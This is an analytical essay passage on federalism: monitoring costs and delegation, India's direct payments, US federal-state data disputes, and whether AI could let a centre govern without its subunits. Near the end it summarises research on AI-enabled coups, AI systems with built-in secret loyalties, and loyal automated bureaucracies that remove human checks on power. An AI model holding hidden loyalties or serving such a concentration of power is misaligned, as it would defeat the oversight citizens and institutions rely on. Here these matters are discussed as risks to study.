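States or cities had police in all four countries, so having police doesn't distinguish the countries that stayed democratic from those that didn't. India's states had the most police. In Venezuela, opposition governors and mayors used their police to protect opposition marches, but these forces were much weaker than the National Guard, and Hugo Chávez controlled the courts and the electoral council. In Brazil, the worry was that state police would side with President Jair Bolsonaro. In 2021, 25 of the 27 governors publicly promised to keep them within the law.

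The two conditions were chosen with knowledge of how these countries had turned out, so they need testing on new cases. The United States became one in 2025, when Trump returned to office with Republicans controlling more state governments than Democrats.

### A federation with nobody outside it

All the federations in the table have neighbours, which may threaten them but may also shelter exiles or help rebels. A world federation would have none, and its members would have nowhere to go if they left. The American lawyer Grenville Clark and the Harvard law professor Louis Sohn drafted the most detailed plan for such a federation in *World Peace through World Law* (1958).

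Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes a plan to amend the United Nations Charter. Voters around the world would elect the General Assembly, and no country would have a veto. Every country would give up its armed forces over ten years, leaving only a World Peace Force with military weapons. World courts could try individuals, including heads of government. Baratta thinks the UN would seldom need the force, because police powers would usually be enough, as they are in a democratic country.

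Sohn argued in The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955) that inspectors could watch future weapons production but could not find bombs that a country had already hidden. He therefore wanted the U.N. police force to have enough atomic weapons to offset those bombs.

Republican theorists such as Deudney, who want force divided so that no ruler holds all of it, would ask who could restrain the World Peace Force. Clark and Sohn limited it to 600,000 full-time soldiers, with no more than 3 per cent from any one country. That was about one soldier for every 5,000 people alive in 1958, far below Madison's ceiling of one in a hundred. But Madison was comparing men with muskets, and the number of people on the other side hardly matters if only the central force has atomic weapons. To guard against this, the plan had a separate authority hold those weapons and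 release them only in an extreme emergency. Much like Germany's Basic Law, it relied on rules and votes rather than opposing force.

Being unable to leave makes the subunits' position worse. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, the centre can keep almost everything its members pay in if they can't leave. Rebels would also have no foreign ally like France, which helped the American revolutionaries.

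Keeping force divided is also dangerous. If members of a world federation kept their nuclear weapons, a war like the Sonderbund War could kill millions in a day. *The Philadelphian system* suggests that the early American union is relevant to nuclear governance, but that union ended in a civil war.

Austria shows that subunits can survive under a central government that controls all the soldiers and police. It gives Clark and Sohn's plan only modest support, because foreign armies occupied Austria until 1955 and it has belonged to the European Union since 1995. Their plan left national governments, courts and lightly armed police in place. If administration protects subunits better than soldiers do, these would be the plan's most important safeguards, but nobody has tested them against a central government with a monopoly on atomic weapons.

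In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on principles for complete disarmament, which included a UN peace force, but neither country disarmed. Each would have had to give up its weapons before it could know whether the other had hidden any, or whom the new force would obey.

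## Do centres delegate because monitoring is costly?

One theory holds that central governments leave power with local rulers because it would cost too much to find out what each province could supply. A centre wants taxes, soldiers or obedience to its laws, and people in the province know better than it does how much they could provide. If the theory is right, cheaper monitoring should bring more direct rule, and some subunits that seem safe today are safe only because they are expensive to watch.

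### The local ruler's share

Suppose a region yields *Y* a year. Under indirect rule, a local ruler collects it and keeps a share *s*, partly as pay and partly by reporting less than he took. Under direct rule, the centre sends its own officials. They keep or waste a smaller share, *t*, but only because the centre monitors them, at a cost of *m*. The centre gets *Y* − *sY* under indirect rule and *Y* − *tY* − *m* under direct rule, so it gets more from direct rule when *m* is less than (*s* − *t*)*Y*.

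If *Y* is 100, *s* is 0.30 and *t* is 0.10, direct rule pays when monitoring costs less than 20.

| | Indirect rule | Direct rule, *m* = 25 | Direct rule, *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region yields | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Local ruler or officials keep | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Monitoring costs | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Centre receives | 70 | 65 | 80 |

When the cost of monitoring falls from 25 to 10, the centre does better to remove the local ruler, even though nothing about the region has changed. The formula also suggests that regions with higher yields lose their rulers first. If monitoring costs 25 everywhere, the centre already directly rules a region that yields 200, because the limit there is 40. Remote regions should keep their rulers longest because they are harder to watch.

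The formula includes monitoring only of the centre's own officials, but the centre could also monitor the local ruler. If spending 3 a year on harvest records cut his share from 30 to 15, indirect rule would bring in 82, more than the 80 from direct rule even when monitoring officials costs 10.

### The Nile and the canals

*Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (Mayshar, Moav and Neeman 2017) analyses this second use of monitoring. In its model, a king wants a governor to hand over her district's taxes. She knows whether the harvest was good, and in a good year she can report a bad one and keep the difference. The king sees only a signal, such as the height of the river. He can pay her a bonus for reporting a good harvest and can dismiss her if she reports a bad one when the signal was good. Dismissal is costly for him too.

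Suppose the district's taxes come to 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one, and four years in five are good. Replacing a governor costs the king 200, and she values next year's income at three-quarters of this year's. If the signal is no better than a coin toss, the king does best by never dismissing her, so she keeps 40 in every good year and he gets 60 every year. If the signal is right nine times in ten, the threat of dismissal becomes worth using, and her bonus in the model is only about 13. The king's average income rises to about 77, even though he wrongly dismisses an honest governor about once in fifty years. The district still has a governor, but she earns less and can lose her post.

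Mayshar and colleagues think the government of ancient Egypt could easily monitor farming. The Nile flooded every summer and soaked fields that farmers had enclosed with dikes, so conditions in any one year were much the same along the valley. Egyptians recorded the height of the flood from the third millennium BCE. In the Middle Ages the government could predict its revenue from the flood's height, and Mayshar and colleagues conjecture that the pharaohs could too. The king could dismiss early governors, who could not pass their posts on to their children. The pharaohs took a large share of the taxes "without engaging in direct control".

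In southern Mesopotamia, now southern Iraq, farmers depended on canals that carried too little water for all the land. The urban families who managed the canals knew which farmers had received water and what they had grown with it, but a distant king did not. A conqueror therefore needed these families to collect taxes. Sargon of Akkad united the cities in about 2350 BCE and placed royal officials beside the old rulers, but his state lasted less than two centuries. The next state, ruled from the city of Ur, lasted about a century.

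The evidence covers only three ancient civilisations, and nobody can measure how much a pharaoh knew about a harvest. Other scholars credit the deserts around the Nile, which kept peasants from escaping their rulers. Mayshar and colleagues reply that deserts cannot explain why southern Mesopotamia differed from the rain-fed north, where towns controlled only the few kilometres around them and many farmers owned their land. They also cite modern evidence from eastern Congo. When the price of coltan rose, fighting stopped around the mines and one armed group took control, because the ore is bulky and easy to tax. A rise in the price of gold, which miners can hide, had no such effect.

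A bigger limitation for federations is that Mayshar and colleagues assume the king already has a monopoly of force. The governor in their model can lie about the harvest but can't fight, sue or vote.

### Letting villagers do the watching

In the 1980s about 700,000 village governments governed nearly a billion people in rural China. They were supposed to build roads and schools and enforce the One Child Policy, and villagers widely suspected their officials of corruption. Peng Zhen, a senior legislator who wanted village elections, said in 1987 that the authorities could not supervise these officials, "not even if we had 48 hours a day". The government then ordered every province to let villagers elect the village chairman, whom the Communist Party had previously appointed. The Party still chose the village Party secretary.

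In *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China* (2021), Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues argue that the centre used local elections to make villagers cheap monitors, because villagers already knew whether the chairman had repaired the road. But a chairman who needs votes has little reason to enforce rules that voters hate, so the centre would lose some control.

To test this, they collected the records of 217 villages for 1986 to 2005. Villages began voting in different years, and within each province the timing was unrelated to any village characteristic the researchers could measure beforehand. They could therefore compare changes in villages that had started voting with those in villages that had not.

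After elections began, spending on public works from villagers' own money rose by about 166,000 yuan a year, compared with a sample average of 95,000. Chairmen also granted about one more exemption from the One Child Policy per village every ten years, on top of an average of one every two years. Less certain estimates suggest that chairmen leased less land to companies and that higher governments seized less. Aid that higher governments controlled did not change, so the centre was probably not just favouring villages that voted.

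The government's revenue grew more than twentyfold in real terms between 1980 and 2015. From 2003 a national reform stopped villages from raising their own fees for public works. Many of the counties that supervise villages began to require permission for village spending and to post officials in villages for a day or two a week. Villages continued to hold elections, but their chairmen made fewer of the decisions.

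Martinez-Bravo and colleagues studied 101 villages to test whether richer counties tightened control more. They measured a village chairman's power by how many of four kinds of decision, such as approving public investment, he signed alone. When a county's revenue relative to its economy rose by one standard deviation, this number fell by 0.42 standard deviations in villages near the county seat. The fall was about a third smaller in villages one standard deviation farther away. The formula predicts this pattern if distance makes monitoring harder, and the pattern remained after they allowed for remote villages being poorer.

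The evidence on why the elections declined is weaker than the evidence on their effects. A county's revenue doesn't directly measure its monitoring costs, and it may have risen along with other things that led officials to tighten control. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues say capacity was necessary for the change but accept that new national priorities may have mattered too. They also found that villages kept more autonomy under older county Party secretaries, who had less chance of promotion, so a county's willingness to take control mattered as well as its ability.

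Chinese villages also had less protection than German Länder or American states. Their autonomy depended on the centre's permission, and a county could reduce that autonomy by changing who had to approve payments.

### When sensors replaced reports

China also provides the clearest evidence that technology can expose what local officials hide. The central government set air quality targets for city officials, and meeting them improved their chances of promotion. But the cities' own environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to higher levels without anyone validating them, so a bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number.

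Between 2012 and 2014 the centre connected the stations to a system that published their readings every hour and raised an alert if one station differed from its neighbours. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared the readings of 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city switched over. Reported PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre. The average after the switch was 99.5, so the cities had been hiding about a third of the pollution.

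The stations kept their old PM10 equipment, so new instruments did not cause the jump. Satellite measurements of haze showed no break on those dates, so the air did not suddenly get dirtier either. Greenstone and colleagues examined 74 cities separately and found clear under-reporting in 33. It tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

This is good evidence that automatic reporting reduces what local officials can conceal. It doesn't show that the centre took over any decisions, because Greenstone and colleagues measured the accuracy of the data and the public's reaction to them, not who decided which factories to close. The centre could use accurate readings to run pollution control itself, or it could leave the work to mayors and hold them to their targets more strictly, as the king does with the governor.

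### Ambassadors and nurses

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) separates two kinds of technology, information and communication, that people usually lump together. In its examples, an ambassador in a distant capital a century ago could decide matters of war and peace, because asking for instructions took too long. Ambassadors can now telephone their ministers, and they decide much less. Over the same period, nurses have gained authority because they can look up what only doctors used to know.

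In their model, workers solve common problems themselves and pass rare ones up to a manager. Workers need knowledge to solve a problem, and the manager needs time to answer a question. When information is easier to get, workers can solve more problems alone and decisions move down, whereas easier communication leads workers to ask more often and moves decisions up.

Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. Plant managers had more freedom over investment, hiring and new products in firms with software that brings together data on orders, stocks and finances. Production workers had more say over their own tasks where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less freedom in firms with internal company networks, which make it easier to consult superiors.

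Firms that trust their managers might also buy different software, so these correlations may not be causal. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier of the data software began. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to adopt the software. For networks, they used differences in telephone regulation that made communication more expensive in some countries. The results became stronger. This supports their explanation if distance from Walldorf affects a plant manager's freedom only through the software, which is plausible but hard to prove.

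Their distinction complicates the formula, which treats monitoring as a single cost. A pollution sensor resembles the company network because it sends facts to the centre. A national database that a village clerk can search may let her settle cases she once had to refer upwards. The data software's effect may also have a second explanation, which is that head office can use the software to check a plant's results and so may risk less by letting the manager decide. Bloom and colleagues prefer their own explanation, but under either one, better information can lead to more delegation.

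Firms are only a rough guide to federations, though. Head office can dismiss a plant manager, and she has no constitution to cite.

### Knowledge that can't be sent upward

The economist Friedrich Hayek would object that some knowledge never reaches the centre, however much the centre spends on monitoring. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is the shipper who earns a living by filling empty space on cargo steamers. Such knowledge changes constantly and is spread among many people, and Hayek thought statistics could not convey it to a planner.

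He was arguing against central economic planning, but his objection applies to provinces too. The formula assumes that a region yields 100 whoever runs it. Suppose the centre's officials know the region less well and get only 85 out of it. After they keep their tenth and the centre pays 10 for monitoring, it is left with 66.5, less than the 70 it would get from a local ruler. Even with free monitoring, the centre would do better to keep the local ruler if its own officials lost more than about 22 per cent of the yield. The canal managers of southern Mesopotamia are probably an example, because their value lay in their day-to-day knowledge of local conditions.

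Hayek's objection supports keeping local staff more than it supports local self-government. A centre can dismiss a province's government and keep the people who know the province, as Papen did in Prussia in 1932. It can also rotate officials to keep them from gaining an advantage in local information. Imperial China did this with its provincial officials, according to research that Mayshar and colleagues cite.

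Technology also changes what information can reach the centre. Hourly sensor readings now let officials in Beijing know the air quality in a particular street at three in the afternoon, but they don't show which factory owner would agree to install a filter if a neighbour did so first.

The centre's attention is also limited. In Bloom and colleagues' model, answering a question takes a manager's time, however easy it is to ask. In the 1980s, posting one official for a day a week in each of China's 700,000 villages would have taken 140,000 people working full-time. Sensors reduce the cost of collecting data, but someone still has to read the data and decide what to do. Alerts help, and AI may help more, but until the data also become quick to read, *m* may fall much less than the price of a sensor.

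### Delegation that the centre didn't choose

Delegation can also win trust, but the formula assumes that the centre delegates only to save money. Using a 2012 survey, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues found that people who were 25 or younger when their county introduced elections trusted local officials more than older people did. The younger group did not have more trust in neighbours, doctors or strangers, so elections may have caused the difference. A government that valued this trust might keep elections even after it could afford to replace them. China's government has kept them, though the chairmen have less power.

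In most federations the centre also had to bargain. Bavaria joined the German Empire by treaty, and Swiss voters rejected a federal security police in 1978. The formula can allow for this by including the cost of taking over, in soldiers, lawsuits or lost elections. If that cost is 15 a year in the example, direct rule brings in 65 even when monitoring costs only 10, so the centre leaves the local ruler in place.

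Some centres also want direct rule for its own sake. The French in Africa seem to have cared more about governing every colony in the same centralised way than about saving money.

### What cheaper monitoring predicts

The evidence supports a narrower prediction than the formula's. When monitoring gets easier, local officials can hide less, and the centre gets more of what it wants from them. Whether the centre also removes them depends on how well its own people could do the work and on what it would lose by taking over. In Egypt and rural China, local officials under closer supervision kept their posts but had less freedom. A subunit might therefore keep its government, elections and police but lose most of its autonomy because the centre checks so many of its decisions, and a count of takeovers would not show that loss.

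Easier monitoring threatens a subunit most if it had been protected by the centre's ignorance. The European Commission knows how Hungary treats asylum seekers, and ICE often knows who is in a resisting state's jails, but both are short of people on the spot. Paying money directly into residents' bank accounts, as India does, can reduce the need for such people, which better information alone does not do.

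Federations have also not become steadily more centralised as monitoring has become cheaper. Belgium's regions have gained powers since 1993, long after telephones and computers made it easier to govern the whole country from Brussels.

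## Can digital identity and direct payments bypass the states?

India's central government, the Union, can now pay labourers under the rural employment guarantee without the money passing through state offices. From 2006, the guarantee promised every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year, mostly at the Union's expense. State and village officials still sign labourers up, find them work and record what they did, so direct payment bypasses the state's administration for only part of the programme.

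### From the worksite to the bank

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, describe the older payment route in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. A village or subdistrict office gave the household a job card. At the worksite, a field assistant noted attendance and output on a paper muster roll and sent it to the subdistrict office, where staff typed it up. The records went to the state government, which released the money, and officials passed it down to a local post office. Some officials claimed wages for people who had done no work, or kept part of what a worker had earned.

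The newer route depends on Aadhaar, a 12-digit number that a central agency issues to each resident and links to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. The labourer's bank links the number to her account. At the worksite, a supervisor photographs the workers with the Union's phone app. Local officials enter each worker's days into the Union's database, and two of them electronically sign an order listing what each person has earned. The Union then pays from its own account. A clearing company that the banks own finds the account linked to each Aadhaar number and credits it. The Union started paying wages from its own account in 2016 and made the Aadhaar route compulsory in January 2024.

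| | Older route | Newer route, by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| List of workers | Village and subdistrict offices | The same offices, in a Union database that requires Aadhaar numbers |
| Record of work | Local officials, on paper | Local officials, through the Union's app |
| Money and timing | State government, using funds mostly from the Union | Union, once local officials have signed |
| Audits | Village meetings and state audit units | The same, but Union officials can also check the records from New Delhi |
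| Political credit | Mostly the politicians who brought work to the village | Disputed, since the money comes visibly from the Union |

A state that keeps the list of eligible recipients can block a direct payment from the Union. In 2019 the Union began paying farmers 6,000 rupees a year directly, but it needed the states to confirm who farmed what land. West Bengal's chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, wanted the money to go through her government and did not join the scheme. Although the Union had the money and the payment system, West Bengal's farmers received nothing from the scheme until May 2021.

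The Union can still influence the lists without keeping them. As it pressed states to link job cards to Aadhaar, the states deleted about 52 million names in 2022–23, more than three times as many as the year before. The Union said the states decided on the deletions, which covered fake cards, deaths, and people who had moved away or no longer wanted work. Critics thought many of the people removed were genuine workers whose papers did not match.

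### What the trials measured

Muralidharan and colleagues tested an earlier system in Andhra Pradesh that used smartcards and fingerprints much as the Union later planned to use Aadhaar. The state government let them randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, adopted the cards. Banks hired local staff who checked each recipient's fingerprints and paid cash in the village. After two years only about half of the payments used the cards, so the results reflect partial adoption.

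Households in the subdistricts that started first earned 24 per cent more from the programme, although the government spent no more on it. The share of money that went missing fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41 per cent. Workers got their wages six to ten days sooner. More households also reported working, apparently because officials could no longer claim wages in the names of people who had not worked, and gave those people real work instead. The reduction in theft was worth about nine times what the system cost.

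Bihar changed how village councils received money, not how workers proved their identity. Councils had received advances based on forecasts, through district and subdistrict offices. Under the reform, they entered workers' names and wages in an electronic system, which released only the amounts they had documented. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2022) compared subdistricts with and without the reform in an area of about 33 million people. Spending fell by 24 per cent while employment rose slightly, so probably much of the earlier spending had paid for work that nobody did. The official database contained fewer fake households, and programme officials' personal wealth fell by about a tenth, but payments took longer. When the Union extended the reform nationwide, spending fell by 19 per cent and stayed lower.

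State governments carried out both reforms and gained control over their own villages and districts, so the trials are weaker evidence that New Delhi can bypass the states than they first appear. A payment system takes power from whoever used to handle the money, but that power can go to a state capital as easily as to New Delhi. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* also warns that many other states have less administrative capacity than Andhra Pradesh and may struggle to copy its reform.

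The reform did much more harm in Jharkhand, a poor state in the east where families buy subsidised grain from ration shops. Under the new check, according to Scroll.in, a customer puts a finger on a device that compares the print with the Aadhaar records over the internet. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied Jharkhand's change with a randomised rollout across 132 subdistricts. The fingerprint check alone did not reduce theft, and it cut benefits by about a tenth for families who had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand. In Rajasthan, which started earlier, only 45 per cent of beneficiaries bought their rations using the check in the first months.

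Later the state began to send each shop only as much grain as officials estimated it needed based on its fingerprint records. Theft fell sharply, but shopkeepers also gave their customers less grain. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point during the reforms. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute most of the harm to how officials managed the transition rather than to the technology.

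These officials mostly worked for Jharkhand. In March 2017 the state's most senior civil servant said the state would cancel every ration card without an Aadhaar number, according to The Wire. The Supreme Court allowed compulsory Aadhaar for welfare in 2018. Jharkhand also claimed Aadhaar had exposed almost 300,000 fake pensioners, but The Wire's *In Jharkhand’s Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable* disputes this. A genuine pensioner who fails to link her number may look the same in the records as one who never existed.

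### Four years without wages in West Bengal

On 9 March 2022 the Union stopped all job guarantee money for West Bengal, which had received more for wages than any other state in 2020–21. It used section 27 of the employment law, which allows it to withhold funds from a state that breaks the rules. Hindustan Times' *Plans in works to revive central rural job scheme, PMAY* reports the Union's allegations of fake job cards, false beneficiaries and repeated refusals to follow central instructions. The unpaid bills came to about 31 billion rupees, including nearly 15 billion in wages for work already done.

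Banerjee's party, a rival of the BJP, saw the freeze as punishment. ETV Bharat's *Centre Allocates Rs 8,500 Cr For Bengal Under VB-G RAM G Scheme* (2026) reports the party's claims that the Union was withholding more than 175 billion rupees and that the state had paid workers from its own funds. The larger figure presumably includes money the state would have received if the programme had continued.

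The Union and the state also fought over credit for a national housing scheme. The Union accused the state of renaming it "Bangla Awas Yojana", or Bengal Housing Scheme. The state could reply that it paid 40 per cent of the cost.

The Calcutta High Court ordered the Union in June 2025 to restart the programme by August, though it allowed the Union to attach conditions against fraud. The Supreme Court refused to overturn that order in October, but the money still did not arrive. The BJP won the state election in May 2026, and within a day officials in New Delhi were discussing how to restart the programme. Mukherjee reports in *Centre announces ₹95,692 crore interim allocation under VB-G RAM G* that the new state government agreed in writing to all the Union's conditions. By June the Union had allocated money to the state again, but the old debts remained in dispute.

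Although the Union had the means to pay workers directly, it did not bypass Banerjee's government to do so. It would have needed people to run the worksites and certify the work, and those people answered to the state. It could only stop paying, which hurt labourers who had no part in the alleged fraud. The freeze did not depend on direct payment, since section 27 dates from 2005 and the Union had always supplied most of the money.

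The freeze did not quickly turn voters against Banerjee either. In the 2024 national election, two years after the freeze began, her party won 29 of West Bengal's 42 seats. She lost in 2026 after 15 years in office, so her defeat has many other possible reasons.

### A fixed budget instead of a guarantee

Parliament replaced the job guarantee in December 2025 with a law usually called VB-G RAM G, which took effect on 1 July 2026. It promises 125 days of work instead of 100. Under the old law, the Union had to pay its share however many people asked for work. The Union now sets an amount for each state every year, and a state that spends more must cover the difference. Mukherjee reports that draft rules would base these amounts on the formula for sharing national taxes and tie part of the money to performance. The law also pauses the programme for up to 60 days a year so that farmers can find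 labour at busy times.

Most states must now pay 40 per cent of the cost, up from about 10 per cent. The Tribune's *West Bengal allotted over Rs 8,500 crore under VB-G RAM G* puts the Union's share for West Bengal up to March 2027 at 85 billion rupees and the state's at 57 billion. Under the old division, the state would have paid about 14 billion of that total. Wages still go by direct transfer. The law also calls for fingerprint or face checks, location tracking at worksites and software that looks for signs of fraud, all of which give New Delhi more information about what village officials do.

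States still choose and run the projects, but the Union has tightened its control over the budget more than its control over the data. A state that hires more labourers in a drought year must pay the full cost of the extra workers itself, however good its records are. Opposition states object to paying four times as much for a programme they have less say over. The Union answers that states will be more careful about fraud when more of their own money is at stake, and that predictable budgets make planning easier.

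### What direct payment is worth

Portability is probably the Union's strongest argument. A family's ration card used to work only at a shop near home, so a labourer from Bihar who moved to Delhi lost her subsidised grain. Since 2022 every state has accepted cards from every other state, because any shop can check a customer against the Aadhaar records. No state could have offered this alone. West Bengal was among the last to join, after the Supreme Court set a deadline in 2021.

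Direct payments can reduce leakage in principle, but the government exaggerates the savings. It claims that direct transfers have saved about 3.5 trillion rupees. In 2016 India's national auditor examined the claimed savings on cooking gas, one of the largest schemes. Subsidy spending had fallen by about 233 billion rupees, but 216 billion of that was due to lower gas prices. The trials are better evidence, and in Andhra Pradesh the benefit went to workers rather than to the government's budget.

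States that oppose the Union mainly fear that it could use the money to force them to comply with other demands. West Bengal's experience supports this fear, especially since courts took more than three years to order payments to resume. These states also complain that central identity checks exclude poor people. They are right about the harm, but state governments often imposed the checks themselves.

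In terms of the delegation formula, Aadhaar makes local officials easier to monitor but not much easier to replace, and the Union hasn't tried to replace them.

### When the states hold the files

In the United States, the states still hold many of the records, and since 2025 the federal government has been trying to get them. In March of that year President Trump ordered agencies to obtain "unfettered access" to data from all state programmes that receive federal money. The legal scholar Bridget Fahey argues in *Data Federalism* (2022) that American governments often find it easier to get data on residents from each other than to collect it themselves, and that this has made data a source of power and a bargaining tool among them. Congress has left much of this exchange unregulated, so officials have arranged it through agreements and shared databases that the public rarely sees.

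Voter registers are the clearest case, because federal law leaves them with the states and the Justice Department had no large programme it could threaten to cut. The department asked states for their complete registers, including confidential details, and compared those it received with immigration databases. ProPublica's *Devoid of Any Factual Basis* counts lawsuits against 30 states and Washington, DC. By mid-October 2026 judges had dismissed 26 of the lawsuits, one state had settled and four cases were pending. Eight of the 26 judges were Trump appointees. The department first relied on election laws that give it little power to inspect the registers, then on a 1960 civil rights law that Congress wrote to stop southern officials from hiding how they kept Black citizens off the rolls. A federal appeals court has upheld one of the dismissals, in Michigan.

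But 18 states co-operated fully, according to CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*, so their residents had to rely on somebody else to object. Individual voters and the campaign group Common Cause sued, and on 9 October Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the whole policy. Her ruling covers registers the department already had, but by then the department had passed data to ICE's investigative branch, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026) reports.

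The federal government had more leverage over food aid, because it pays for most of it. In May 2025 the Department of Agriculture, which had previously reviewed only samples, demanded the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone who had applied since January 2020. That August it threatened to withhold up to $338 million a quarter from California and $134 million from Illinois. Twenty-one states and Washington, DC, sued, and Judge Maxine Chesney blocked the cuts within two months of the threat. In February 2026 she blocked a second attempt.

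Chesney's reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion to Enforce* (2026) depends on a clause in the food-aid law that opens state records to the department "subject to data and security protocols agreed to by the State agency and Secretary". She read this to require an agreement before access, and found that the proposed protocols would let the department share data with bodies that the law excludes. But she also said that a state may not refuse a reasonable protocol, and that the right to inspect includes the right to hold a copy, so a more carefully written protocol might succeed. Twenty-eight states had already handed over their data, as Raymond reported for Reuters. In August Chesney declined to stop the government from suing Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania separately for theirs, according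 to Mealey's *States, D.C. Can’t Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap* (2026).

The states were in a weaker position on Medicaid. They run the programme but routinely send its enrolment records to the federal health department, so ICE could ask one federal agency instead of fifty states. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the department from sharing the records with ICE for the 20 states that had sued. In December he allowed it to share six kinds of information, which the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data* lists as citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. An address is most of what ICE needs to find someone. Chhabria kept the block on other medical data and, in September 2026, ruled that ICE may not see the records of immigrants with valid visas,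 according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*.

The states have done best where the federal government did not already have the records. But all three sets of rulings so far rest mainly on existing statutes, which Congress could change. In *Printz* the Supreme Court left open whether the anti-commandeering rule protects a state from a law that only requires it to hand over information. If Congress passed such a law for voter registers or food aid, the states would first have to establish that the rule protects them.

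## Could AI let a centre govern without its subunits?

Even if the American federal government had won all its lawsuits over state records, it would still have needed people to read the files and drive to the addresses in them. State and local governments employ most of the people who do this work, and Congress can't order them to help. Since 2025 some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that governments may soon need far fewer people. If they are right, a centre might no longer need its subunits to co-operate.

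### An argument in four steps

Applied to a federation, the argument looks like this:

1. A centre depends on its subunits for manpower, for local knowledge and for the consent of officials who could refuse.
2. AI can replace all of these.
3. The centre will have this AI before its subunits do, or will be the only government that has it.
4. So a subunit that refuses to co-operate no longer withholds anything the centre needs.

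Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove a check on governments, though they consider the state as a whole. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police, which gives citizens some power over what governments do. Soldiers whom a government treats badly can overthrow it, or stand aside while others do. Police can refuse an order, individually or as an organisation. In a federation, a police force that answers to a governor is one such organisation. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to replace soldiers, police and officials with AI for ordinary reasons, like saving money and keeping up with rival countries, so the check could disappear without anyone planning it.

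They also expect governments to rely increasingly on taxes from AI profits. That would weaken the German Länder in particular. Their offices collect the federal government's income tax from tens of millions of people, but a federal government funded mainly by a few AI companies could collect its taxes with a small staff of its own.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that anyone who wanted to seize a state has so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. It warns of AI workforces that obey a single leader, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and a small group having exclusive access to the strongest AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise lists "loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies" among the ways power could become concentrated.

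Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, are less sure of the outcome. They ask what would happen if governments had AI that matched skilled adults at most mental work. They borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between a state strong enough to crush society and one too weak to govern it. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by letting officials follow residents' behaviour in real time or by giving private groups enough power to ignore officials altogether.

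Most of this work concerns the state as one body. Kulveit and colleagues discuss states without separating a centre from its subunits, and Davidson and his co-authors write about a small group taking over the whole state. Bullock and colleagues list independent courts and the separation of powers among the institutions of free societies, but not federalism.

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, draw on early modern Protestant political thought to argue that federal agencies may not force algorithmic systems on local authorities, and that a local government may lawfully turn down federal money that comes with such conditions. Their argument addresses whether a state may refuse, while the four-step argument is about whether refusing would still achieve anything. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, use federalism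 as a model for how powers in society should check one another. They treat certain AI systems as a fourth power beside people, companies and the state, and they count the state as one power whichever level of government is in charge.

Even if all four steps are right, the conclusion applies only to safeguards that depend on the centre needing its subunits' help. Alberta kept its powers through oil and voters, and Carinthia kept its powers through a coalition in Vienna, so those protections would be roughly unchanged even if AI replaced every clerk and police officer.

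### Reading a million people's messages

East Germany, which abolished its Länder in 1952, is the usual benchmark for mass surveillance. In 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees for 16.4 million people, or one for every 180, and roughly 189,000 informers. That is about 5,600 employees and 11,500 informers per million people. The employee figures somewhat overstate the surveillance effort, because they include foreign spies and a regiment of guards. But the work was slow, with around 2,000 people opening some 90,000 letters a day, or about 45 each.

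Suppose a centre today wanted to review everything that a million residents write, say on the phone and do with their money, and that a reviewer took 20 minutes to review one resident's day. That would take 333,000 hours a day, or about 122 million a year. A reviewer who works eight hours a day, 220 days a year, provides 1,760 hours, so the centre would need about 69,000 reviewers, twelve times as many people as the Stasi employed per million residents.

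Suppose that software now does the first reading, and that 1,000 of the residents are organising a strike that the centre has banned. The software flags 900 of them, and also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else, which adds 9,990 people. If a reviewer spends two hours a month on each of these 10,890 people, about 150 reviewers can do the work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes AI as bringing a "dramatic reduction" in the cost and labour of surveillance at scale, and that description is accurate on these assumptions. Even if the software flagged ten times as many people, 1,500 reviewers would be enough.

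The software is much worse at identifying whom to arrest. It wrongly flags just 1 per cent of innocent people, but organisers are so rare that only about one in twelve of the people it flags is organising anything.

### Ten thousand arrests

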